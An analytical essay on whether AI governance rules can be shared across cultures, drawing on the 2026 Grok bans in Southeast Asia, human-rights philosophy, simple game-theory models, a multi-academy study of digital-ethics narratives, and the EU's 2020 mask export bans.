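# Global AI governance and cultural difference: whether rules can be shared worldwide, and what coordination failures teach

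## What it means for governance to be global and to respect cultural difference

Global AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and institutions by which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across national borders. Its instruments range from voluntary principles to binding treaties, and governments have added many since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Anyone drafting one has to meet two demands that often conflict, international coordination and respect for cultural particularity. International coordination means that states adjust their conduct to one another, by treaty, standard or practice, to reach a result none can reach alone. Cultural particularity is the claim that a community's own values, history or way of life should shape the rules that bind it. The people who drafted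 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s faced the same difficulty, and much of the current argument over AI rules repeats theirs.

### Three countries block a chatbot

In January 2026, three South-East Asian governments acted within a week against Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs inside the social network X and let users turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia followed within a day, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Indonesian minister Meutya Hafid called such images "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens" (Marketing-Interactive, 2026). Malaysia lifted its restriction in late January, after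 confirming that the company had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on the condition that X keep its promise to obey Indonesian law (AFP, 2026, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*).

Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, attributes the bans to the three governments' experience of blocking websites rather than to religious conservatism. They had already blocked sites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and had the legal powers and routines in place. Two of the countries have Muslim majorities and the third is mostly Catholic, but other religious societies saw the same images and did nothing comparable. Trajano also argues that national bans have limits, because users find ways around them, harmful content moves to places with fewer rules, and people stay unprotected wherever the safeguards are weakest.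 Someone in a country without a block can still put an Indonesian woman's photograph through a chatbot. Her protection depends on other countries' rules as well as Indonesia's, yet Indonesians have a fair claim to decide their own rules.

### Why coordinate, and at what price

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) briefly lists reasons for and against international coordination. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. One reason to coordinate is that harm crosses borders, since a system built in one country can injure people in another. Firms may also move to wherever the rules are laxest (regulatory arbitrage), and incompatible national standards can split markets and make safety measures less effective. Governments differ widely in their capacity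 to regulate. These differences in capacity matter more because so few countries build the systems. Of the notable AI models that appeared in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so nearly every other government is mostly regulating systems built abroad.

Global coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list lost national sovereignty, lost regulatory experiments (if everyone adopts one rule, nobody learns whether another would have worked better), and long negotiations among countries with different priorities and values. Common rules can make it harder for a country to fit its own rules to its culture, economy and institutions. Bengio and colleagues do not settle where coordination is worth these drawbacks or what form it should take.

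How much a shared rule affects cultural difference depends on what it covers. A country gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a common file format for safety reports, which has little to do with anyone's way of life, but it could give up much more by agreeing to a common definition of obscenity. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, but it does require attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

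### Four meanings of "cultural difference"

When someone objects to a common rule on cultural grounds, the objection can be of quite different kinds.

The most obvious kind of cultural difference is a difference in values. Coeckelbergh's *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025) contrasts the weight Europeans give to individual privacy with the weight East Asians give to collective harmony. If the contrast is accurate, rewording a shared rule will not remove it, so either one side gives way or the rule leaves the matter to each country.

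People can also share a value and interpret it differently. Coeckelbergh cites Rueda and colleagues, who criticize the word "dignity" because writers have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Both camps could sign a declaration that AI must respect human dignity and still disagree about whether a nursing home should use these robots.

Elsewhere, countries share values and interpret them the same way but differ in their priorities. The forewords to the International AI Safety Report are a mild example. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about building a secure future and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called model openness and fair access to computing power and data essential. Neither rejected the other's aims. Such differences are the easiest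 to bargain over, because a country that wants safety tests can offer computing power in exchange to a country that wants it.

The last kind is a state's interest that its government presents as its people's culture. Coeckelbergh warns against using cultural difference as an excuse, and describes how nationalists can reinterpret ethical principles to fit their own story. According to ASEF Culture360's notice of *Universality, cultural diversity and cultural rights* (2018), Karima Bennoune, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, recommended that no state should invoke culture or tradition to defend breaches of international human rights. There is no sure way to tell such a claim from a sincere one, but it helps to ask whether the people the rule would hurt hold the value their government attributes to them.

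### Universalism, relativism, pluralism

Universalists hold that some standards, usually human rights, bind everyone whatever their culture. Governments endorsed this view in paragraph 5 of the World Conference on Human Rights' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993): "All human rights are universal, indivisible and interdependent and interrelated." Under the declaration, states must bear in mind national and regional particularities and differing historical, cultural and religious backgrounds, but they have the duty to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". On that wording, a government may cite culture to explain how it protects a right, but not to justify failing to protect it. This is the strongest available answer to a state that presents its own interests as cultural values, but it is less persuasive to people who never accepted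 the framework. Coeckelbergh, drawing on the philosopher Wong, objects that Western countries have often shaped the human-rights agenda and that some communities put the collective before individual rights.

Relativists hold that a moral standard has authority only within the culture that produced it. Their best-known text is the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote and the association's board submitted to the UN commission drafting the Universal Declaration. Herskovits argued that individuals develop their personality through their culture, so respect for individuals entails respect for cultures. He added that science has found no technique for ranking cultures by quality. He also argued that standards and values "are relative to the culture from which they derive", so a declaration that grows out of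 one culture's beliefs is to that extent less applicable to mankind as a whole. The statement was a response to colonialism, in which Europeans and Americans had used talk of a civilising mission to deny millions of people control over their own affairs.

Herskovits also wanted the Declaration to include a right of people to live by their own traditions, but that right would have to hold everywhere, including in cultures whose traditions deny it to others. He hoped that a people's underlying values would restrain governments that oppress their own citizens, but this works only where those values condemn the oppression. The American Anthropological Association later moved away from his position. Its members voted for a declaration in support of human rights in 1999, and its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) treats human rights as inherent in human existence, while adding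 that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another.

Pluralists accept that people will go on disagreeing about foundations and look for agreement on political principles or norms of conduct instead. The American philosopher Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, described a political conception of justice that opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines could all affirm. He distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests on self-interest or group interest and lasts only while circumstances favour it. He meant the idea for a single constitutional democracy whose citizens already share a democratic tradition, and mentioned relations between states in a footnote, as a later extension. The Canadian philosopher Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, extended the idea from one society to many.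 He envisaged countries and civilisations agreeing on norms of conduct "while disagreeing on why they were the right norms". Taylor was hopeful but doubted that the language of rights could be the shared element without changes. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, saw the Western legal culture of rights as dangerously individualistic. Taylor thought other societies might be able to adopt the legal forms without the Western philosophy of the individual, or the philosophy without the legal forms.

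The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, looked for the common ground lower down. Rawls was mainly interested in people who quarrel over particular cases and can still share abstract principles. Sunstein was mainly interested in people who cannot agree on principles and can still agree on cases, and called the result an incompletely theorized agreement. Some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, some for the stability of ecosystems, some because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law. The Grok bans have this shape. Indonesia's minister spoke of human rights and dignity, Malaysia's regulator of obscene and manipulated content, the Philippine authorities of cybercrime and the sexual exploitation of children, and all three demanded stronger safeguards before they would restore access. (They acted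 in parallel, without a joint text, so this is convergence more than agreement.)

Sunstein also described the opposite case, in which everyone endorses an abstract principle without agreeing on what it entails. Legislators tell an agency to be "reasonable" and leave others to work out what that means. International texts on AI that commit states to fairness or dignity carry the same risk, because they leave the parties' disagreement to whoever applies them. Agreements on practices are easier to verify, since outsiders can check whether a country stops a chatbot from undressing people in photographs but can hardly check whether it honours dignity. But Sunstein was writing mostly about judges, who have to decide the case in front of them and go on working together, whereas a state can withdraw from negotiations.

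### Two games

States that agree on everything may still fail to act together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two ways this happens.

In a coordination game, all players gain if they make the same choice, but they may disagree about which choice is best. Suppose that countries A and B each have a design for the digital mark that identifies AI-generated images. If both use A's design, A gets a payoff of 3 and B gets 2, because B has to rebuild its software. If both use B's design, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If each keeps its own design, the marks don't work across the border and both get 0.

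| | B uses A's design | B uses B's design |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's design** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's design** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both countries use the same design, neither wants to leave, because if both use A's design, B would drop from 2 to 0 by switching. The difficulty is getting to a shared design, since both end with nothing if each holds out for its own. If they choose independently and each picks its own design three times in five (the odds at which neither can do better by changing its own odds), they end up with different designs 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's design.

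Engineers could instead build a gateway, software that translates between the two marks, at a cost of 0.5 to each country. Each country would keep its own design, worth 3, and end with 2.5. Neither would gain by leaving, since it would get 2 by switching to the other's design and 0 by cutting the link. The gateway creates no extra wealth in this example, because the total is 5, the same as when one country adopts the other's design and they get 3 and 2. But neither country is left worse off than the other, so neither has a reason to hold out. Each does better with the gateway than by adopting the other's design as long as the gateway costs it less than 1. The European Union linked national contact-tracing apps in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic.

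A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Suppose two countries trade a scarce medical product. If both keep exporting, each gets a payoff of 3. If one bans exports and the other keeps exporting, the first gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both ban exports, each gets 1.

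| | B keeps exporting | B bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps exporting** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A bans exports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better with a ban whether B exports (4 against 3) or bans (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both ban and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by exporting. A gateway between their systems wouldn't help, even if it worked perfectly, because a lone ban would still yield 4 and the side that kept exporting would still get 0. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty of more than 1 on every ban would be enough. With a penalty of 1.5, a lone ban yields 2.5, less than the 3 from exporting, and answering a ban with a ban yields −0.5, less than the 0 from exporting.

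Repetition can also deter export bans. If each country exports until the other bans exports, and never exports to it again after that, a ban gains a country 1 today and loses it 2 in every later round. If each round counts *d* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which outweighs the gain when *d* is above one third. A government in an emergency may well give the next round less weight than that.

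In the coordination game, culture can be the reason each country prefers its own design, and a gateway lets each keep the design it prefers. Culture does not cause the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries with identical values, religion and law would still ban exports, so more dialogue about values would not help them.

AI safety may be either kind of problem or neither. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may trade safety for speed, particularly when they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. If a government would prefer to slow down once it was sure its rivals had, reliable information about them might be enough to persuade it. If it would rather race ahead even then, because it values the lone advantage more, that information would only help it decide when to defect.

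### How alike, and how binding

Lawyers distinguish three ways to coordinate national rules. Harmonisation means making the rules the same, so that Indonesia and Malaysia, for instance, would require the same tests for image generators. This is the choice of a single design in the coordination game, so some country has to give up its own. Interoperability means letting different national systems or rules work together. Each regulator keeps its own tests, but a company files its results in a format that both can read. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts what the other has approved, so a chatbot that passed in Malaysia could enter Indonesia without a second review. This saves companies the most work but requires the most trust between governments. Unless the countries first agree on minimum standards, it also encourages arbitrage, because companies will apply wherever approval is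 easiest.

Other terms describe how firmly a text binds. Soft law consists of agreed texts that states expect one another to follow but that create no legal obligation. Coeckelbergh suggests starting there, and soft law may be enough for a coordination game, since no country gains by leaving a shared standard. A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, chose this form for its treaty on AI. However, making a treaty binding does not by itself change a payoff. If a treaty against export bans has no inspections or penalties, a frightened government still has the same 4 to gain from imposing one.

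## Whether values differ: a study by eleven academies of science

A government that rejects a common rule on cultural grounds usually implies that its people hold different values from the people who wrote it. Between 2022 and 2024, the Austrian Academy of Sciences and ten other academies, including those of China, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and the United States, looked for such differences in how people judge digital technology, in a project called Academies for Global Innovation and Digital Ethics (AGIDE). They expected regions to stress different values, but *Narratives of Digital Ethics*, the project's 2024 report by Wendehorst, Eitenberger and colleagues, found that experts across the world named much the same core values, such as justice, dignity and privacy, and gave them roughly the same priority. The experts differed in the stories they told about who threatens those values,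 who suffers and who should step in. If this is right, disputes over whose values belong in a treaty are partly misdirected.

### How the academies looked

The team interviewed 75 experts in 28 countries between October 2022 and November 2023. They defined an expert as someone with inside knowledge of digital ethics who helps to define its problems, so lawyers, philosophers, doctors, computer scientists and activists could all qualify. The academies proposed the first names, and further names came through those contacts. The interviewers named no technologies and let each expert pick the ones that mattered most.

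The team also held three workshops in 2023, with 29 invited speakers. The speakers described a good digital future for their region, reported what non-experts think, and named the stereotype about their region that annoyed them most. In the third workshop, members of the project's own working group read six deliberately provocative sketches of the future, including one about public spaces full of cameras and facial recognition. They noted the values each sketch brought to mind, then looked for shared principles in small groups. The groups produced similar lists for each sketch, but the lists changed a good deal from one sketch to the next. This suggests that the values people name depend more on the technology under discussion than on their country, though it is weak evidence on its own because the participants already belonged to the same project.

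Experts everywhere valued freedom, but they did not agree on what it meant. In Western settings it tended to mean freedom from surveillance and a free choice about one's own data. Wendehorst and colleagues explain that this choice looks different in more communal settings, because one person's data also reveals things about relatives and neighbours. People there may think of freedom as better opportunities for the whole community, or as the community's control over its own data. The two camps on care robots differ in the same way, since both appeal to dignity.

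### Eight dimensions and five stories

The project defined a narrative as a story that people tell repeatedly, often with a protagonist, an antagonist, a conflict and a plot. The researchers sorted what they heard along eight dimensions, each with three possible answers.

Two dimensions are moral assumptions. People may judge what is good by harmony and virtue, by duties and rights, or by consequences. They may think a society is fair when everyone fills their proper role, when everyone has equal chances in practice, or when the same rules apply to all. Two more describe the protagonist, who may be an individual, a community or an ecology of living and non-living things, and who may benefit passively from technology, suffer from it or actively use it. Another two describe the conflict. The main worry may be exclusion from prosperity, harm, or loss of autonomy, and the threat may come from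 governments, the technology industry or other users. The last two describe the remedy. It may lie in culture and education, in law, or in technology and markets. People may find it legitimate because it evolved gradually, capable people decided on it, or those affected chose it themselves.

With three answers to eight questions, the scheme allows 6,561 combinations. Five broad patterns stood out.

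| | Coloniality | Beneficiary | Harmony-Opportunity | Silicon Valley | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The good** | harmony or duty | harmony or duty | harmony | consequences | duties and rights |
| **Fairness** | proper roles or equal chances | proper roles or equal chances | proper roles | same rules for all | equal chances |
| **Protagonist** | community | community or ecology | ecology | individual | individual |
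| **Position towards technology** | victim | beneficiary | actor | actor | victim |
| **Main concern** | exclusion and exploitation | prosperity | safety (Japan), prosperity (China) | autonomy | autonomy |
| **Source of threat** | foreign governments and firms | other states | other users (Japan), governments (China) | other users | technology industry |
| **Remedy** | local technology, or law | culture and education | culture and education | technology and markets | law |
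| **Legitimacy** | self-determination | gradual evolution | gradual evolution (Japan), decision by the able (China) | self-determination | self-determination |

The Coloniality pattern came mainly from participants who spoke about the Global South and its colonial past. The Beneficiary pattern appeared in contributions from India, Thailand and parts of the Middle East, and Harmony-Opportunity in those from East Asia. Another pattern is named after the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal data. Wendehorst and colleagues call their types an oversimplification and warn against reading them as descriptions of regions. One person may tell different stories about different subjects, and may not act on any of them.

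### The same laptops in two stories

In Denmark, the personal data of schoolchildren who used Chromebook laptops went to Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In the GDPR pattern, each pupil is the protagonist of this story and Google is the antagonist. The pupil has lost control over information about herself, so legislators should forbid the transfer unless she or her parents agree.

Suppose the same laptops arrive in the schools of a former colony, and someone there tells the story in the Coloniality pattern. The protagonist is the community, whose children supply a foreign company with data, the raw material for products it will later sell back to them. The remedy is a local firm that builds the software and keeps the data in the community, or an international law against such extraction.

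Both storytellers want to protect the children's privacy. A consent form is enough in the first story but does almost nothing in the second, because parents who sign individually still hand over the whole community's data. A local company that never asked the parents might satisfy the second storyteller but would outrage the first. Some rules would largely satisfy both, such as a ban on the supplier using pupils' data for anything except teaching. Someone drafting rules who knew only that everyone values privacy would have no reason to prefer this ban to the consent form.

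The example also shows that the project's line between values and narratives is less sharp than it sounds. Someone who thinks a fair society is one where people keep to their proper roles disagrees about fairness itself with someone who wants the same rules for all. Wendehorst and colleagues note that the first view can lead to attitudes that others call racist or sexist. But they classify this disagreement under narratives, as one of the eight dimensions, and then report that values are alike. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that people everywhere use the same names for values and share many concerns, but conceive of some of those values differently.

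### Stories within the European Union and India

The types fit even the EU badly. The GDPR pattern has dominated its lawmaking for decades, but Nordic countries traditionally thought more about the community and preventing harm, were less critical of technology firms, and preferred ombudspersons and education to regulation. In Central and Eastern Europe, where trust in government has long been low, people fear surveillance and trust big companies more than public authorities. The patterns also change. After the Chromebook affair and disputes over the scoring of parents and facial recognition, Danish opinion moved roughly into line with the GDPR pattern. Britain has moved towards Silicon Valley's approach since Brexit, though how far is unclear.

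The EU's own institutions have found it hard to move away from their story about individual rights. With the Data Governance Act and the Data Act, legislators tried to free up data for the European economy, an aim in tension with the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible. According to Wendehorst and colleagues, they could not openly challenge the focus on individual rights, so they presented the measures as "user empowerment". As a result, the measures relied on individual users to act, for example by exercising a right to move their own data, when shared data pools under public supervision might have served the purpose better. A story that voters firmly believe can therefore limit what a government can propose.

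India is listed as an example of the Beneficiary type, but the project's specialists on India found four different stories there, none of which fits that type throughout. Upwardly mobile young people stress the benefits of technology and their own autonomy, and trust technology companies, yet want the government to protect their privacy. Some older people see themselves as potential victims, blame the companies for disrupting their culture, and favour regulation. The government puts the nation at the centre of its story and is hostile to anyone it sees as a risk to national security, the dominant culture or the safety of the young. Public-interest groups and intellectuals challenge the other stories in the name of equity, community and autonomy. An Indian delegation that spoke of "Indian values" at a treaty conference would most likely be presenting the government's story.

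### Experts and everybody else

These national portraits draw on the specialists' earlier research as well as the project's data, which Wendehorst and colleagues acknowledge has limits. They questioned experts, in English, and heard from few younger people. They worried that the experts might repeat familiar stereotypes or have built their reputations on extreme positions. Because its scope and time were limited, the project also did not establish whether the stories cause the differences between countries' policies or merely reflect them.

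These limits all make the study more likely to find that values are shared. English-speaking specialists who read the same literature have probably learned a common vocabulary, which makes them less likely than other people to disagree about whether dignity matters. Wendehorst and colleagues cite Fjeld and colleagues, who reviewed 36 sets of AI principles from around the world and suggested a similar reason why the principles are growing more alike, namely that a fairly small group of people who know one another drafts most of them. The same doubt applies to treating UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as evidence of shared principles. In the project's favour, the researchers reported a result that contradicted their expectation.

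Evidence from ordinary people points to larger differences. In the Moral Machine, a 2018 online experiment that Wendehorst and colleagues mention as related work, participants decided whom a driverless car should spare when it could not spare everyone. They made about 40 million choices, and the countries fell into three clusters. People in all three generally preferred to save more lives, but the clusters differed in how strongly they held other preferences, such as sparing the young before the old. AGIDE did not find such differences of priority. However, the Moral Machine's participants were self-selected, and the experiment forced them to rank lives, which a discussion of principles never does, so people who agree that every life matters can still answer differently.

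The same gap between experts and publics appears in views on privacy. In a 2009 survey that Wendehorst and colleagues also cite, Cho, Rivera-Sánchez and Lim questioned internet users in Bangalore, Seoul, Singapore, Sydney and New York. Users from more individualist countries were more likely to worry about intrusions, although age, gender, education and income mattered too.

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) also consulted experts, but asked them to define five common AI values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context". They identified 62 candidates, and 14 people from 10 countries completed an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. Participants described privacy as something that families and communities hold together, and fairness as access and representation. They took transparency to mean being able to trust a system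 and question its decisions, and considered technical disclosure a poor substitute. One participant described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain and became uneasy about sharing their data when nobody could explain.

Participants named three barriers to AI rules that fit their countries:

- The frameworks carry outside assumptions. An expert from Ghana said that platforms apply their own rules on nudity although local perceptions and laws differ.
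- Institutions fix narrow interpretations in place. Privacy laws, for instance, recognise only the individual, and industry has the ear of policymakers.
- Unequal conditions decide who takes part. People who have little experience of AI, or who are struggling to meet basic needs, rarely join a debate on governance.

This study is small, and seven of its ten countries had only one participant. Its question also invited people to find a cultural difference, so it is unsurprising that they found some. Oguine and colleagues credit a remark about Māori families to a participant they list under Bangladesh, so it is unsafe to tie a quotation to a country. Some of what they call translation gaps also have little to do with culture. People in a village without electricity would call an AI service unfair whatever their traditions. Frimpong's (2024) literature review, *Cultural and Regional Influences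 on Global AI Apprehension*, similarly traces many African fears about AI to dependence on Western technology. Still, two teams working separately found that experts accept the common list of values but interpret it differently. AGIDE's researchers emphasize the acceptance, while Oguine and colleagues emphasize the difference.

### Misunderstanding or disagreement

In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, writing from Cambridge and Beijing, made a hopeful case about cooperation between East and West. As Gabbott summarises it in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, they argued that people usually underestimate how much mistrust comes from cultural misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. They also argued that countries can often agree on a practical rule without agreeing on the principle behind it.

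Two examples support the point about misunderstanding. In 2019 the Chinese government reportedly banned over 100 apps for data privacy breaches, though many people in the West assume that Chinese companies can harvest personal data as they please. The United States had no general federal privacy law at the time. The other misunderstanding came from one word in an English translation of China's 2017 plan for AI, in which the country was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took this to mean that China intended to dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, later explained that China wanted to become a global centre, not the only one.

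AGIDE's results count against the picture of two civilisations with opposed values, and to that extent they support the thesis. But they don't show that misunderstanding is the main obstacle. Europeans who want to restrain technology companies and Americans who want to leave them alone can understand each other's documents and still disagree. The Ghanaian expert who complained about the platforms' nudity rules understood those rules. Most of the barriers described in Oguine and colleagues' interviews are likewise matters of money and authority, which better mutual knowledge would not remove.

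Some misunderstandings also serve someone's interests. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is among American technology companies, and that the supposed need to stay ahead of China serves to justify moving too fast. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing that certain privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. An accurate translation will not persuade a firm to drop an argument that protects its business. None of these studies measures how much of the mistrust comes from error and how much from self-interest, so the thesis's central comparison remains a judgement.

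The claim about practical agreement holds up better. It applies Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements to relations between states, and AGIDE gives an example. Wendehorst and colleagues see a single global trend towards law and regulation, which people support for different reasons. Contributors associated with China increasingly saw big technology companies as a threat to traditional values, some American experts had grown more critical of the industry, and Europeans were defending individual rights. All of them could support a law on technology companies, but not necessarily the same law, as the school laptops show. Agreeing on one depends on finding provisions that fit more than one story.

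AGIDE's interviewees disagreed about how far to take such agreements. Some wanted a charter of principles that each country would apply in its own way, but others objected that so much room for interpretation might make it meaningless. Some preferred a few binding laws, modeled on cooperation against cybercrime. Others thought global governance unrealistic, and perhaps undesirable, because it would crowd out solutions that make sense locally. So people who name the same values can still disagree about how much law countries should share.

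### Whether culture stands still

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, argues that universalists and relativists both treat culture as static, either as a closed moral system that outsiders must respect or as a set of local variations on a universal code. Younas lists the 2020 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and co-authors among works that still treat culture as a perspective to be managed. Younas instead proposes "cultural co-genesis", the idea that ethical values often come into being through exchange between cultures. Fairness in AI, for example, might draw on distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity together.

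The charge that the 2020 paper treats people's views as fixed is only partly fair, since its aim of correcting misperceptions assumes that views can change. AGIDE's findings do support the wider point about change. Danish opinion shifted within a few years, and in parts of Asia people who had seen themselves as passive beneficiaries of technology began to see themselves as actors. But the GDPR pattern hardly changed when the EU's own legislators pushed against it, so some stories change much more easily than others.

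Younas offers two cases as evidence. The first is how different traditions interpret the arrival of powerful beings. Western writers on AI often imagine a rival species that may destroy humanity, whereas in Islamic accounts of the end times, for example, powerful figures appear as part of a moral journey under divine guidance. This difference helps explain why a warning about AI may sound strange to some audiences. It does not show whether a particular machine is safe, and Younas accepts that some of the risks are legitimate.

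The other case is a reading of Linking AI Principles, a database of over 100 ethics frameworks from governments, companies and research institutions. Younas finds ten recurring themes, from fairness and privacy to sustainability and long-term responsibility, and takes the overlap as a sign that cultures are already creating ethics together. But Younas derived the themes by interpreting the database's keywords. The overlap could also arise because later drafters copied earlier ones, or because the same few people worked on many of the frameworks. The field is small enough that Yi Zeng, who helped build the database, also co-wrote the 2020 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh and sat on AGIDE's working group.

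The text of a declaration cannot show whether its provisions were co-created or copied, because the wording would be the same either way. The drafting record can answer this if it shows who proposed a provision, who objected and what changed as a result. Oguine and colleagues' participants asked to take part in drafting, as co-authors of the rules. Younas also wants different traditions to take part on equal terms from the outset, but offers no procedure for this and does not explain what should happen when the exchange ends in disagreement.

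## The European Union in March 2020: export bans and closed borders

In March 2020, several members of the European Union (EU) stopped selling masks to one another, and 14 of the 27 brought back border checks because of COVID-19. These countries had written laws together for decades, and they shared a court and a single market in which goods move freely. Most also belonged to the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. If cultural misunderstanding were the main obstacle to common rules, they should have cooperated well.

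### The mask bans

France confirmed the EU's first COVID-19 case on 24 January 2020. Three days later, national officials told the Health Security Committee, where member states discuss health threats with the European Commission (the EU's executive), that they were well prepared on the whole. None indicated a need for more protective equipment (European Court of Auditors, *The EU's initial contribution to the public health response to COVID-19*, 2021).

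A month later, governments were restricting exports of medical supplies. Italy, where the virus first spread locally, required export licences for protective equipment from 26 February, according to Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. In early March France announced that it would requisition all masks made there, in effect an export ban. Germany banned exports of protective equipment on 4 March. Its decree applied to other EU countries as well as the rest of the world and allowed exceptions only under strict conditions, according to the law firm Allen & Overy in *Germany lifts Covid-19 prompted export ban for personal protective equipment* (2020). The Czech Republic halted exports of disinfectant, and on 8 March Bulgaria banned exports of certain medical equipment.

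At a crisis meeting of health ministers that week, one speaker complained that two countries were blocking all exports and said this was "not in the spirit of the EU". Medical Xpress (2020) also quoted the Dutch minister Bruno Bruins, who asked for solidarity in times of scarcity, "especially within the EU". A spokesman would not say whether the French and German measures were legal.

On 13 March the European Commission warned that national measures could cut supply chains, and gave the example of a member state that had banned or restricted exports of 1,324 products, including paracetamol. In a letter, it called bans within the EU "not acceptable". It argued that they did not stop people with little need from hoarding, risked shortages in other member states and provoked countermeasures. It added that some bans kept firms from delivering supplies that EU countries had ordered jointly. According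 to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission also threatened Germany with infringement proceedings, in which it takes a member state to the EU's court for breaking EU law.

On 15 March the Commission adopted a regulation that required exporters to get authorisation from national authorities before sending protective equipment out of the EU. It was to last six weeks. Germany lifted its ban on 19 March, in light of the new regulation according to the barrister Lester (2020) in *Germany lifts export ban on medical protective equipment*. France withdrew its measure on 23 March. Germany had kept masks from its neighbours for 15 days, and France had done so for about three weeks.

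### A prisoner's dilemma, and what ended it

The bans fit the prisoner's dilemma, since Germany could expect to have more masks by keeping its own, whatever France did. The Commission's claim that bans did not even prevent hoarding at home complicates this, because a ban that doesn't help the country imposing it is a mistake rather than a self-interested choice. But governments acted on what they expected to gain, and Germany's stated purpose was to secure its own supply.

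The countries were also less evenly matched than in the two-country table. Most of the EU's production of protective equipment was in the Czech Republic, France, Germany and Poland, and three of these four restricted exports at some point. Countries without mask factories had no masks to withhold in return, so fear of retaliation did little to restrain the large producers.

The threat of a court case probably did little to deter governments either. Infringement proceedings often take years, and the court will not hear a case once the breach has ended, as the European Court of Auditors explains in *Free movement in the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). A government that wants to keep its masks for three weeks faces almost no legal risk.

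The regulation reduced what a government gave up by reopening trade with its neighbours. A national ban had kept masks from buyers outside Europe as well as from neighbours, but after 15 March the EU's own controls restricted sales outside Europe. Suppose these controls add 1.5 to the 3 that each country gets when both export. They add nothing to the 4 that a country gets when it alone bans exports, because it already keeps all its masks. If its partner exports, a country now gets 4.5 by exporting too, compared with 4 from a ban. But a ban is still the best response to a ban, so each government also needs some confidence that the others will reopen. The Commission could provide that confidence by pressing Berlin and Paris at the same time.

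Reed Smith's *The EU's response to COVID-19* (2020) likewise attributes the French and German withdrawals to both the Commission's urging and the new EU-level tool. The dates suggest that the tool mattered more. On 12 March, before the regulation, Germany agreed to license exports that another member state vitally needed, but only if German needs were covered first. It dropped the restriction entirely four days after the regulation. But two governments over three weeks are too little evidence to separate the causes with confidence.

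The dilemma remained because the barrier had only moved to the EU's outer border. At first the authorisation rule applied even to Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, which belong to the European Free Trade Association and trade closely with the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU restricts exports of virus protection equipment until end of April*. The Commission exempted them on 20 March, but Switzerland introduced its own export licences on 25 March. By late April the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries with export restrictions on medical supplies, only 13 of which had notified it of the restrictions. Between 26 April and 26 May, however, EU authorities approved 95% of more than 1,300 export requests, and about 13 million masks left the EU.

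### Lorries and travellers

When Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the export scheme, she warned that border checks inside the EU were threatening supply chains and making shortages more likely (Medical Xpress, *EU limits medical equipment exports in virus fight*, 2020). The next day Germany began checks at its borders with Austria, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The number of EU countries with such checks peaked in April.

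The Commission published guidelines on border management on 16 March, and on 23 March it told governments how to set up "green lanes", border crossings that keep freight moving. It also built a network of contacts in the national transport ministries to clear blockages quickly, and later an app that showed lorry drivers the waiting times at 178 crossing points. The European Court of Auditors considers the green lanes a major achievement. Freight was an easier problem than masks, because every government wanted food and medicine to arrive and none gained by holding up the lorries that carried them. Governments mainly needed a common procedure.

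Common rules for travellers took much longer. The Commission proposed them on 4 September 2020, and the Council, in which national governments meet, adopted them on 13 October, seven months after the borders closed. Governments agreed on shared criteria for judging how badly a region was affected and on a map that coloured regions green, yellow or red. The rules were a non-binding recommendation, a form of soft law. In June 2021 entry conditions in member states still ranged from quite open to very restrictive, and the EU was about to try a digital certificate instead.

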